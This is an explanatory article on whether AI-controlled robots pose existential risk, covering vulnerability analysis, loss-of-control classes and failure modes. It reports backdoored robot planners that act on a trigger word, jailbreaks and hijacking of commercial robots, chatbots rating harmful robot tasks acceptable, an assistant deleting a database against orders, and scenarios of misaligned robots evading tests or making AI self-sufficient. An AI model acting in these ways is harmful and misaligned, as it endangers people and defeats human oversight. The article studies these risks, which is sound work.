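# Existential risk from AI robots: what a serious vulnerability analysis would need to establish

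## What is being claimed when AI robots are called an existential risk?

Existential risk from AI robots is the possibility that machines controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future. An AI robot is a machine together with the AI that controls it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, count any device that has at least one powered moving part and acts with some autonomy. Their definition includes drones, driverless cars and factory arms as well as humanoids, but excludes a chatbot that can affect the physical world only through the people who read its answers. Researchers call the AI in these robots "embodied AI" or "physical AI".

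The fear is as old as the word "robot", which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced in 1920 in *R.U.R.*, a play about artificial workers who rebel against their makers. But *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that the typical robot at work today is still a single-purpose industrial machine that paints cars or assembles circuit boards, and that about five million of these are in use. Humanoids remain rare, with roughly 2,500 shipped in 2024 and around 82,000 projected for 2026. The larger change is in software, where companies have spent billions of dollars since late 2023 on putting large, general-purpose AI models in control of robots.

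### From an instruction to a movement

An AI robot has sensors, such as cameras, microphones and touch pads, that measure its surroundings and the position of its limbs. It has motors that drive wheels, rotors, legs or fingers. Its controller, a computer and its software, turns sensor readings into motor commands. In older factory robots, the controller is a chain of separate programs for perceiving, planning and moving, which engineers tune to one job. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe the new machines as a combination of two older technologies: industrial robots, which have little capacity to reason, and chatbots, which have no body. They also admit that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device.

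The robot foundation model combines them. It is a large trained model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements across many tasks. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new non-profit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a popular way to make one. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from vast numbers of pictures and texts to answer questions about images. The model works with tokens, numbered units that each stand for a fragment of text or image, and answers by predicting one token after another. The developers reassign the tokens it uses least so that each stands for a movement. Then people steer a robot by remote control through many tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instructions and the motions. The developers train the model on these recordings until it outputs the action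 tokens that reproduce the operators' motions. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. Some designs differ in the last step. In π0.5, which Alt and colleagues discuss, a separate network generates a short run of movement all at once instead of token by token.

Large models are slow, and a robot that waits for an answer may drop what it is holding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) therefore divided the model into two parts. The large part ran in the cloud, on computers in a data centre, and responded in under 160 milliseconds. A much smaller part ran on the robot's own computer, turned that response into motor commands and compensated for the delay. The whole process, from camera image to a short series of movements, took about 250 milliseconds. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*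 (2026) takes this division further. Its cloud model plans from a slightly outdated image while a small network on the robot processes the current one. A module on the robot merges the two, so the robot never has to stop and wait for the cloud.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration in which a humanoid called Apollo 2 was told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and set it down in the right place. In Google's system, a reasoning model interprets the request, breaks it into steps and tracks progress through the cameras, while a vision-language-action model generates the movements of legs, arms and fingers. The request can be spoken, since the vision-language-action model converts what the robot "sees and hears"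 into motor commands, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

Google also offers a smaller model that runs entirely on the robot, without a connection. Driverless cars plan on board for the same reason, since a car cannot stop at a junction whenever it loses signal. The newest version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, still runs on cloud servers and has some delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Where the model runs also affects safety. A company can watch and restrict a model on its own servers, but the Physical AI Safety Institute argues that a model inside a machine somebody else owns is harder to protect against hacking and tampering.

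These systems are impressive but still narrow. According to a company figure reported in Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Apollo 2 robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted car parts into trays with a 96% success rate in factory trials at Mercedes-Benz. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* notes that Google had trained the previous version specifically for every task in its demonstration video. A robot foundation model is therefore general in the sense that one model can learn many tasks, which does not mean that the robot can do whatever a person asks.

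### Which outcomes count as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the modern idea of existential risk in 2002. He included both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and any permanent, drastic limit on what that life could become. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise treated extinction as one of several kinds of threat to humanity's long-term future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) builds on both and names three endpoints covered by the term "existential catastrophe": human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment.

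A global catastrophe is worldwide harm on a vast scale from which humanity could still recover. A disaster that killed billions of people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors had enough knowledge, tools and organisation to rebuild.

A collapse is irreversible if the survivors can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. The death toll alone cannot establish this, because the survivors of an equally deadly disaster might still be able to recover. Recovery may take centuries and need not restore today's institutions or technology, so a society's failure to recover by a particular date does not show that it never will.

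Extinction is a stricter claim still, because it means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. If everything else collapsed but a few fishing villages survived, humanity would not be extinct. An argument for extinction therefore has to show more than an argument for collapse, because people live in very different places and some depend far less than others on the systems that a disaster would destroy. Sienicki and Sienicki also assume that no successors, such as descendants of another species, carry humanity's prospects forward.

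People can be permanently disempowered without anyone dying. They could be healthy and prosperous while automated systems made every important decision, and have no realistic way of ever changing that arrangement. Civilisation would not have collapsed, and may function better than ever. A country that lets an AI system manage its electricity grid is not permanently disempowered in this sense if it can still take back control.

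Permanence is the difficult part to establish. Neither evidence of severity nor a low estimate of the chance of recovery is evidence that a disaster would be irreversible. The definitions also depend on words such as "viable" and "meaningful", for which Sienicki and Sienicki set no threshold. They acknowledge that disempowerment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. People could therefore agree on all the facts about a highly automated future but disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

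### Three claims under one name

People who call AI robots an existential risk mean different things. Some mean that the robots themselves would be the source of the danger. Others mean that a state, a criminal or another AI system would use robots to cause harm. A third group means that robots could do for an AI what it now depends on people to do.

The claim that robots are the source of existential risk rests on misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers and users did not intend. The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that a capable but misaligned robot could act on its goals directly, without having to persuade anyone to help. The institute is concerned about models that pass every test and then cause harm in use, rather than about ordinary failures. Published success rates for robot foundation models are around 80–90% in controlled tests, but the institute expects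 manufacturers to fix ordinary failures because nobody would buy the product otherwise.

One reason for doubt is that robots are still physically limited. Rachman and colleagues take robot safety seriously, but they describe mechanical hands that fall far short of human ones and humanoids that a strong wind can knock over, and they call forecasts of millions or billions of robots "wildly speculative". Another is that a robot is only as dangerous as the intelligence that directs it, in which case work on making AI models safe already covers robots. The institute replies that robot foundation models are designed and trained differently from chatbots, so safety training for one may fail on the other. That is a good reason to study robot models separately, but it does not show that such a model would develop a harmful goal of its own.

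The claim that robots are an instrument doesn't require misalignment, because the danger can come from an operator whom the robots obey exactly. Alt and colleagues give the clearest political version of this claim. Coups have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to take part. If a military automates enough of its work, the number of people who must agree falls from thousands to a few at the top. Perlo and colleagues also mention the possibility of a coup, and cite experiments in which researchers got past the safety training of commercially available robots. The operator could also be an AI system with no body of its own that gains control of machines other people have built.

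How far misuse could go remains an open question. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that armed forces did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between severe and permanent harm also applies here. Past dictatorships have fallen, so a robot-backed coup would be existential only if the robots made the resulting dictatorship permanent and worldwide.

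The last of the three claims concerns dependence. AI systems run on hardware that people build, power and repair. Robots that could do this work would make AI systems and their machines self-sufficient, able to maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour. Alt and colleagues also make this claim, writing that in the extreme case robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. Such robots might never attack anyone, but they would make people unnecessary by doing the work of electricians, miners and mechanics. The limits that Rachman and colleagues describe probably matter most for this claim, because a self-maintaining economy would need very large numbers of robots with good hands. Opinion in the field has changed quickly, though. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind whom they quote, says that three years ago he did not expect robots in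 daily life within his lifetime and that he now expects them in five to ten years. Robots that can do household tasks such as making a bed would still be far from able to run a chip factory.

Answering one of these claims may leave the others unresolved, or even strengthen them. A perfectly obedient robot would remove the worry about robots with goals of their own, but it would also be the ideal soldier for a coup. Robots with flawless safety records could still supply the labour that lets a dangerous AI in a data centre do without people. The writers also have professional ties to the subject. The institute and the founders of Convergent Robotics are seeking support or collaborators for work on the problem they describe, and Brady belongs to the team behind Gemini Robotics 2.

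### The objection that AI has no body

A common objection to warnings of AI catastrophe is that AI is software. On this view, it needs people to do physical tasks such as digging, carrying or shooting, and people can refuse.

The objection is weak if taken literally. Sienicki and Sienicki answer that a body is one channel of influence, and that others include software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. Much of the modern world already runs on software, and language models can operate other programs. But they caution that experiments with such tools do not establish that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

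A narrower version of the objection is stronger. Some tasks require hands, and an AI system without a robot must find a person to do them. The Physical AI Safety Institute calls this a human bottleneck and illustrates it with a case now before the courts. Google's Gemini allegedly directed a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He waited, but no truck came, and he went home. The institute concludes that the bottleneck would not have stopped a robot in his place, but a robot would have had no truck to destroy either. The institute also notes that the alleged behaviour grew out of a long conversation, and that it knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted.

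More importantly, it also concedes that an AI system today would certainly get physical work done more easily through people than through a robot. If so, robots currently add little to what a dangerous AI could do, and the argument depends on machines that do not yet exist.

Capable robots would nonetheless weaken the objection because they could replace human helpers, each of whom is a separate chance for a harmful plan to fail. A person given a strange instruction may ask what it is for, refuse, call the police or lose interest. Developers can train robots to refuse too, and Google tests whether its reasoning model rejects unsafe actions. But the protection would then depend on the quality of that training rather than on the independent judgement of many people.

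How much robots would weaken the objection depends on which human work they would have to replace. A robot replacing a single accomplice would need to complete one task, perhaps only once. Replacing everyone who keeps an AI system running would require robots to mine, manufacture, transport and repair, year after year, and to make their own replacements.

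## What separates a vulnerability from an existential threat?

Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers bypassed the safety training of commercially available robots. Computer-security specialists would call the weakness they exploited a vulnerability. Disaster researchers use the word differently, and a reader who confuses the two meanings can mistake a product defect for a danger to humanity.

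### Two meanings of vulnerability

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing password check. Public catalogues give each known flaw an ID number, and analysts score its severity, most commonly from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The base score depends on how easy the flaw is to exploit (whether an attacker can do it over the internet or needs the device in hand, and whether they need a password) and on how much they could then read, change or shut down.

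A score of 10 means roughly that a stranger could take over the product from anywhere with little effort. It doesn't measure how many copies of the product exist, where they are or who relies on them. A flaw in a toy robot that sold 300 units could score 10. Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in 2018, affected most of the processors Intel had made over two decades, but it scores only 5.6 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database because an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine and can then only read data. An organisation can adjust a score to its own circumstances, but even the adjusted score doesn't estimate what would happen to a city, let alone to humanity. The scale is meant to help technicians decide what to repair first, and it does that reasonably well.

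In disaster research, a vulnerability is a condition of the people who face a danger. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, define it as a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes humanity more likely to succumb. They treat risk as the product of a hazard (the external source of danger), a vulnerability, and exposure (the contact between the two). A strong earthquake is a risk to a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings or institutions would fail (vulnerability).

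*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the same formula but cautions that the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. The formula helps identify places to intervene. A driver, for example, can lower the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seat belt. The paper also divides the product by the ability to cope, since accidents pose less risk to a society that recovers well from them.

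A software flaw can be a vulnerability in both senses. Liu and colleagues list Meltdown and a related chip flaw, Spectre, among the weaknesses that could contribute to an existential outcome, because so much of the world's digital infrastructure uses the same chips. They also list "zero-day" flaws, which a product's maker doesn't yet know about, when an intelligence service keeps them secret for its own use. In these cases, a flaw matters more to society when more depends on the affected component. A flaw with a middling score in a robot part that hospitals, ports and farms all relied on could therefore deserve more attention than a flaw that scored 10 in a less widely used part.

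An existential threat is much larger than either kind of vulnerability. It is a complete route from an initial failure to an existential catastrophe, in which every barrier fails. A barrier is anything that can interrupt the route, such as an off switch, a response force or a surviving population.

### The route from failure to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki describe such a route as a sequence. An AI system is involved in a hazardous event, which has consequences in the real world. Those consequences spread widely, and people fail to stop them. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and humanity fails to survive it or recover from it. The order is illustrative, since some steps may happen together and extinction could occur during the catastrophe. Slow routes through growing dependence on AI may involve no catastrophe. But each step needs its own argument, because each is a different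 claim.

Evidence of an initiating failure is the easiest to obtain. A laboratory test, an incident report or an entry in a catalogue of flaws may be enough if it concerns the system as people actually use it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the same model can pose different risks with different tools, permissions and supervision. A test in which a robot's language model agrees to a dangerous request shows that its safety training failed, but not that the robot would carry out the request.

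To establish physical effects, someone has to examine how strong and fast the machine is, who is nearby, and whether its force limits still work after the software has failed. An intruder who can watch through a robot's cameras has violated the owner's privacy but may be unable to move its arms. Physical trials and injury records can settle much of this, but they are evidence about one machine in one place, and even a fatal accident is not evidence that the same thing will happen elsewhere.

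A local accident would become a global problem if its damage spread around the world. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts scenarios by the critical system that breaks, the mechanism that spreads the damage globally, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it. A critical system is one whose disruption could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In an asteroid impact, the critical system would be the food supply, dust in the atmosphere would spread the damage by blocking the sunlight that food production needs, and the failure of prevention would be the lack of technology to deflect the asteroid.

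Their classification is a useful test for robot scenarios, because many stories about rebellious machines specify neither a critical system nor a spread mechanism. A dangerous robot, like a regional crop failure, falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something spreads the harm. Avin and colleagues describe how a cyberattack could cascade through mines, power plants and health systems at the speed of digital communication, and how a self-copying program could make it faster still. A robot failure could spread in two ways, and each needs its own evidence. The fault may reach more robots, or the damage may reach systems that contain no robots, as when a stalled warehouse leaves shops without food.

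Work on infrastructure gives some support to the second possibility. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models by Buldyrev and colleagues in which failures pass back and forth between linked networks, making the pair more fragile than either network alone. Feedback can make a failure worse. For example, a communications failure lasts longer if it slows the repair crews. But real networks have alternative suppliers and emergency procedures that a model may leave out, and a cascade can also stop or reverse.

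The analysis must next show that people would fail to intervene, which rapid spread alone doesn't establish. A fault could reach every robot of one make within an hour and end an hour later when the manufacturer shuts the robots down. The analysis should also explain why nobody noticed, or why those who noticed could not act. Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, and how often they then succeed in stopping it. Researchers could run such trials today, though good results with current robots might not hold for more capable ones.

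A failure can be unstoppable without being very harmful, so an analysis would also need to establish how much damage it could do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. To show that a robot failure could do this much damage, an analyst would need evidence, mostly from outside robotics, on how long food stocks last, how many power stations can restart without outside help, and whether people could do the machines' work by hand.

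Evidence is thinnest for the last step, from catastrophe to permanent loss. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds strong reasons to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation, but says it is unclear how plausible it is that they would cause extinction. The uncertainty is at least as great for robots as for nuclear war, since nuclear weapons already exist. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand global catastrophes, including large-scale cyberattacks. Islands, places that grow their own food, well-governed countries and decentralised systems tend to do better. No place is resilient against everything, and even Australia, which does well across the widest range of scenarios, would need trade and international cooperation. An argument for permanent loss has to explain why even the most resilient of these places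 would not recover.

Sienicki and Sienicki call their method failure-mode analysis, a term from engineering, where teams score each way a part can fail by how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no calibrated scores and estimate no probability of extinction, so readers can't use their sequence to calculate how likely the complete route is, though they can use it to find a missing step in an argument.

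Liu and colleagues have a deeper objection to analyses that begin with a dramatic event. They argue that a sufficiently terrible hazard may be enough to end civilisation but isn't necessary, because small shocks have destabilised societies that were already fragile. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report in which the United Nations' disaster-reduction office takes a related view, looking for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe when they combine with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. This is a good reason to study society as closely as the robots. A fault that stops every delivery robot would be an emergency in a city with no human drivers left, but only a nuisance if there were still plenty of them.

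### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues that most harmful processes pose essentially no risk of extinction because humanity has three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience.

Prevention works because people tend to avoid and discourage activities that hurt them. A dangerous process gets past this layer if it needs little human help, if nobody foresees the harm, or if the people responsible want the harm or cannot coordinate to avoid it. Response begins once people recognise that something is causing great damage and work together to limit it. The process gets past this layer only if it hinders their efforts or has too much momentum to stop. Resilience is the remaining defence after a global catastrophe. People live all over the planet, some of them cut off from outside contact for months at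 a time and some with several years of stored food. To cause extinction, the process has to kill all of them or prevent the survivors from ever recovering.

Extinction is most likely from dangers against which all three layers of defence are weak. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to spend substantially on each layer rather than perfect one. They also warn about underlying conditions, such as bad global governance, that could never cause extinction by themselves but would weaken the defences against other dangers.

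They also distinguish catastrophes by how they grow. Some are large from the beginning. Others cascade through many moderate steps, as an infection does when it spreads from person to person. Still others grow enormously in one or a few steps, which they call leverage. A software update that reaches every robot of one model is an example of leverage, and it leaves people much less time to respond than a fault that appears in one robot after another.

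Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards which seem separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. For example, an emergency team adds little protection if it coordinates over the network that has just failed. Three layers therefore may not provide three independent chances to survive, and an analyst should ask what each layer depends on before counting it as separate protection.

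The framework also applies only to extinction, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Scattered communities with large food stores are an excellent defence against extinction, but they would do little to protect people from disempowerment.

### How severe is a loss of control?

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase could describe anything from a robot ignoring a command to put down a cup to a machine takeover of the world. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tried to separate such cases in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025). They found that official definitions disagree. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, already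 happens. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

One proposal divides loss of control into three classes. "Deviation" covers events that cause limited harm and are easy to contain, such as a coding assistant deleting a company's database after its user told it to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people eventually do so, perhaps at enormous cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

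Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They started with a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. They then adjusted that figure for inflation. For the upper boundary, they used $550 trillion to illustrate existential catastrophe.

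To see what other writers meant by loss of control, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of these ended in extinction. The other eight were bounded, and included failures of national infrastructure, pandemics and a war. None of the 12 fell below the $1.4 billion threshold. In November 2025 the researchers also judged that no AI incident had yet reached the level of the scenarios.

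The classes give people a vocabulary for events between a minor accident and the end of the world, where most of the concrete scenarios lie. The measurements behind them are weaker. Stix and colleagues set out to rate each scenario by its severity and by its persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, but they used the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore puts a brief disaster and a lasting one in the same place if they cost the same, although permanence is what separates a global catastrophe from an existential one. The scale is also logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of damage. The $1.4 billion line sits at 62 out of 100, which can make a national emergency look more than halfway to extinction, even though the upper boundary represents almost 400,000 times as much damage. The team left out disempowerment because it was too uncertain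 to put a cost on.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a serious loss of control if something goes wrong. This use of "vulnerability" is close to the disaster researchers', because the weakness is partly in how people have deployed the systems. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so perfect alignment would not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues think society would very likely face such a threat eventually, but their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate the likelihood of any particular scenario.

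### A flaw in a household robot's update channel

A lot has to go wrong before a vulnerability becomes an existential threat. Suppose a company sells a humanoid robot for housework and updates its software over the internet. The robot should accept only the company's software, but the check is faulty, so somebody else could install their own. A security analyst might well give the flaw a severity score close to 10 out of 10.

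To turn the flaw into an initiating failure, someone must find it before the company repairs it and want to use it. The company could also cause the failure itself by sending out a bad update. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call the attack a malicious risk and the bad update an accident. Both are plausible, and they need different prevention. Better checks on who issued the software would stop the attacker but not the company's mistake.

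Causing physical harm with a robot is harder than compromising its software. Faulty software is most likely to leave the robot standing still, and an intruder may only want its camera images. An attacker who wanted the robot to hurt people would need software that could control that particular body competently, and robot foundation models still fail at some of the tasks their developers train them to do. A robot could still injure someone by dropping a pan or falling on a child, but a sustained attack would be harder because the target could leave the room and the robot's battery would run out.

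The flaw would spread easily among robots of the same model because one update can reach them all, but the number of robots limits the harm. If all of the roughly 82,000 humanoids projected to ship in 2026 were this model, there would be one for about every 100,000 people on Earth. Robot vacuum cleaners are in millions of homes, but they can do little harm. To be existential, the damage would also have to spread beyond the robots to a critical system, and no power station, water supply or harvest depends on laundry-folding robots.

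Even if the attack spread, it would become an existential threat only if owners could not switch the robots off or keep them from charging, the company could not shut down its update service, and the authorities could not help, all for long enough to matter. Some of this could happen. The company's repair might depend on the channel the intruder had taken over, and a disabled owner who relied on the robot for care might hesitate to turn it off. But it is hard to see why owners, the company and the authorities would all fail for weeks.

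The attack would still fall far short of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If each robot cost $20,000 and the attack ruined all 82,000, the loss would be about $1.6 billion, just over Stix and colleagues' threshold for a national-level event. Even if every robot killed one person, which is an absurd assumption, the death toll would be 82,000. That would be among the worst attacks in history, but well below several million deaths. Society would also recover, because nearly everyone would be alive and the farms, power stations and governments would be intact.

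The sequence would therefore most likely stop at physical effects, with a robot that freezes or spies on its owner. If it got further, it would probably stop because the damage didn't reach anything society depends on. Both judgements are based on what robots can do in 2026, how many there are and where they work. If the same flaw were in millions of capable machines that repair power lines and move food, an analyst would have to reassess the later steps, even though the flaw's severity score might be the same.

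## In what ways can AI-controlled robots fail dangerously?

The faulty update channel would let an outsider break into a household robot, but a robot can also be dangerous without a break-in. It may misread its surroundings or carry out a harmful order from its own operator, or the AI that controls it may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Even robots that work perfectly could do harm in the long run if people lost the ability to manage without them. Because these failures have different causes, evidence for one kind is rarely evidence for another.

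### Errors of perception and planning

A robot acts on its own estimate of its surroundings, so an early error can carry through every later stage. Suppose a delivery robot's vision software identifies a glass door as an open doorway. The planner chooses the shortest route, which leads through the door, and the wheels follow it exactly. The robot crashes even though its planner and wheels worked correctly.

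*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers to trace chains of failure. It divides a robot's abilities into five layers: perception; cognition (making sense of the scene); planning; action and interaction with people; and "agentic" abilities such as long-term memory and using software tools. Each layer makes the robot more capable but also adds new ways to fail. A face-recognition lock can only misidentify people, but a driverless car can also plan a bad route, and a robot with a long-term memory can keep repeating an unsafe action because of one corrupted record.

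Planning errors are hard to rule out because the same movement can be safe in one place and harmful in another. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) notes that tilting a kettle is the same action whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Engineers can put a cage around a factory arm because they know its path in advance, but they can't know the path of a robot that makes a new plan for every kitchen. Success in a prepared setting is therefore weak evidence of safety elsewhere. Barez describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing this year in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, but it ran on a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it.

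A robot can also see a person correctly and then judge them badly. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, using two large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B a short description of a robot's job and of a person, then measured the probability each model assigned to a few possible actions.

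When deciding how far a robot should trust a factory co-worker, GPT-3.5 gave low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people. When the robot needed help with a heavy box or with cooking dinner, the model almost always chose to ask a person without a disability over a person with one, whatever the disability. Mistral chose a disgusted expression for a robot meeting Christians, Muslims or Jews. Both models also gave low rescue priority to white and able-bodied people, so the bias was not always against disadvantaged groups.

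These tests did not use a robot. For the bias to affect anyone, a robot would have to learn or guess the person's characteristics, pass them to the language model and act on the answer. Designers can help prevent this by withholding such information from the model, although a robot that talks to people will pick up some of it anyway.

On perception, Li and colleagues mostly cover errors that somebody causes on purpose. Of the 29 attacks on camera vision in one of their tables, 15 altered image data inside a computer and 14 altered something in the physical world, such as a road sign. These experiments show that an error is possible, but not how often robots make it when nobody is trying to fool them. An ordinary error, such as driving into a glass door, also isn't part of an attempt to cause harm, so the harm usually ends with the accident unless many machines make the same mistake at once.

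### Takeover by an outsider

A robot has to accept commands from sources such as its owner's phone or the manufacturer's servers. An outsider who can impersonate one of these sources gains the same power over the robot. To injure someone, the intruder must reach the robot's computer, gain permission to run commands on it, and then make the body do something dangerous. Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can take over the computer, but they have much less evidence about what an intruder could do with the body.

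The best-documented case is the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot's computer. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that the flaw is officially catalogued and also affects some of Unitree's four-legged robots. An older robot dog, the Go1, had a separate weakness that let outsiders watch remotely without logging in.

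Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the G1 sent a status report to remote servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. The reports covered the battery, the position of the body, the temperature and load of each joint, and which of the robot's services were running. The researchers saw that the robot's cameras and microphones produced streams it could send, but they had captured only ten minutes of reports and wrote that their inspection could not confirm that any surveillance took place. The security company Recorded Future later made a stronger claim in a caption in its overview *Hacking Embodied AI*, which states that researchers found the G1 quietly transmitting audio and video.

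In another experiment, the team ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on the manufacturer's cloud servers, but the researchers did not launch them. A hijacked robot may therefore be useful to an intruder even if it never moves, because it is a computer inside someone's building.

The researchers describe the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, rates it B+ and notes that one layer of encryption withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. If that is the best in the industry, many other robots are probably easier to take over. However, Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which developed the hacking agent, and the paper concludes that humanoids need defences of the same kind, so commercial interest may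 have influenced the findings.

Evidence about attackers taking control of a robot's body comes mainly from demonstrations. Recorded Future describes researchers who took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it perform physical actions. It also reports that, outside the laboratory, a hacker used Ecovacs robot vacuums to broadcast obscenities and racial slurs. Recorded Future reports no injuries in either case.

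An outsider can also interfere much earlier, while the robot's software is still being trained. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) studied this in planners, which are language models that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for a robot. The team's tampering made them behave normally until a request contained a chosen word, and then produce a harmful plan.

The tests covered seven language models. When the trigger word was present, the tampered planners produced the harmful steps 97–100% of the time. Without it, they behaved safely in more than 99% of cases. An owner would have had little reason to suspect tampering, because in a household simulator the tampered planners completed ordinary tasks about as often as untouched ones. Average completion rates for the different models ranged from 45% to 71% with tampering and from 37% to 69% without it.

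The team then connected a tampered planner to a real robot, an arm with a gripper on a wheeled base. Toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand lay on the table. When someone asked the robot to serve an apple and included the chosen word, it carried out a plan that ended with cutting the toy hand.

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that the threat can be fatal, and Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, presented the test as a hacked humanoid stabbing a hand. The robot was not a humanoid, and the hand was a toy that could not pull away. The test does show that a harmful plan can pass from a corrupted language model to real motors without anything stopping it. A commercial robot might have a separate check that rejects any plan to cut a hand, but Al Nahian and colleagues leave defences to future work. The attack also requires access to the training process and someone to give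 the robot a request containing the trigger word.

### Harmful use by the robot's own operator

An operator who wants to cause harm can give the robot a harmful order without breaking into its systems. The robot's language model interprets the order, and the robot either refuses or obeys. It will refuse only if the developers trained the model to refuse harmful orders and the model recognises that this order is harmful.

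In the second half of their study, Azeem and colleagues tested whether models recognise harmful orders. They gave 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail, poisoning and domestic abuse, to four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot to imagine controlling a robot with arms, a camera and a voice. Each chatbot rated every task twice, once for both acceptability and difficulty, and once for difficulty alone.

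| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four chatbots accepted one task, taking a mobility aid such as a wheelchair away from its user. They rejected instructions more reliably when they named a crime than when they described one. All four rejected "sexual predation", for example, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The researchers considered a model unsafe if it failed even once, as an aircraft engineer would a critical part, so every model failed.

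King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) brought the study wide attention that November. The statement announced the study's journal publication and called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. It describes how "robots" responded to harmful instructions, but the researchers tested only chatbots, which answered in text. They ran each condition once, so small differences between the chatbots may be due to chance.

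The acceptability ratings are more informative than the feasibility ratings, because the feasibility round asked only about difficulty and gave the chatbot no column for objections. A chatbot that truthfully answered that a robot could steal something would have failed. Some tasks were also ambiguous. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that their blackmail example, in which a robot takes someone a photograph and asks for $200, might be an ordinary sale in an art gallery. But taking away a person's wheelchair without permission has no innocent explanation. The chatbots are almost three years old, and the one based on the most capable model made the fewest errors, so newer models may well do better, though this study can't show that.

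Barez and colleagues have also found that text alone can persuade the models in several robots to disregard their safety rules.

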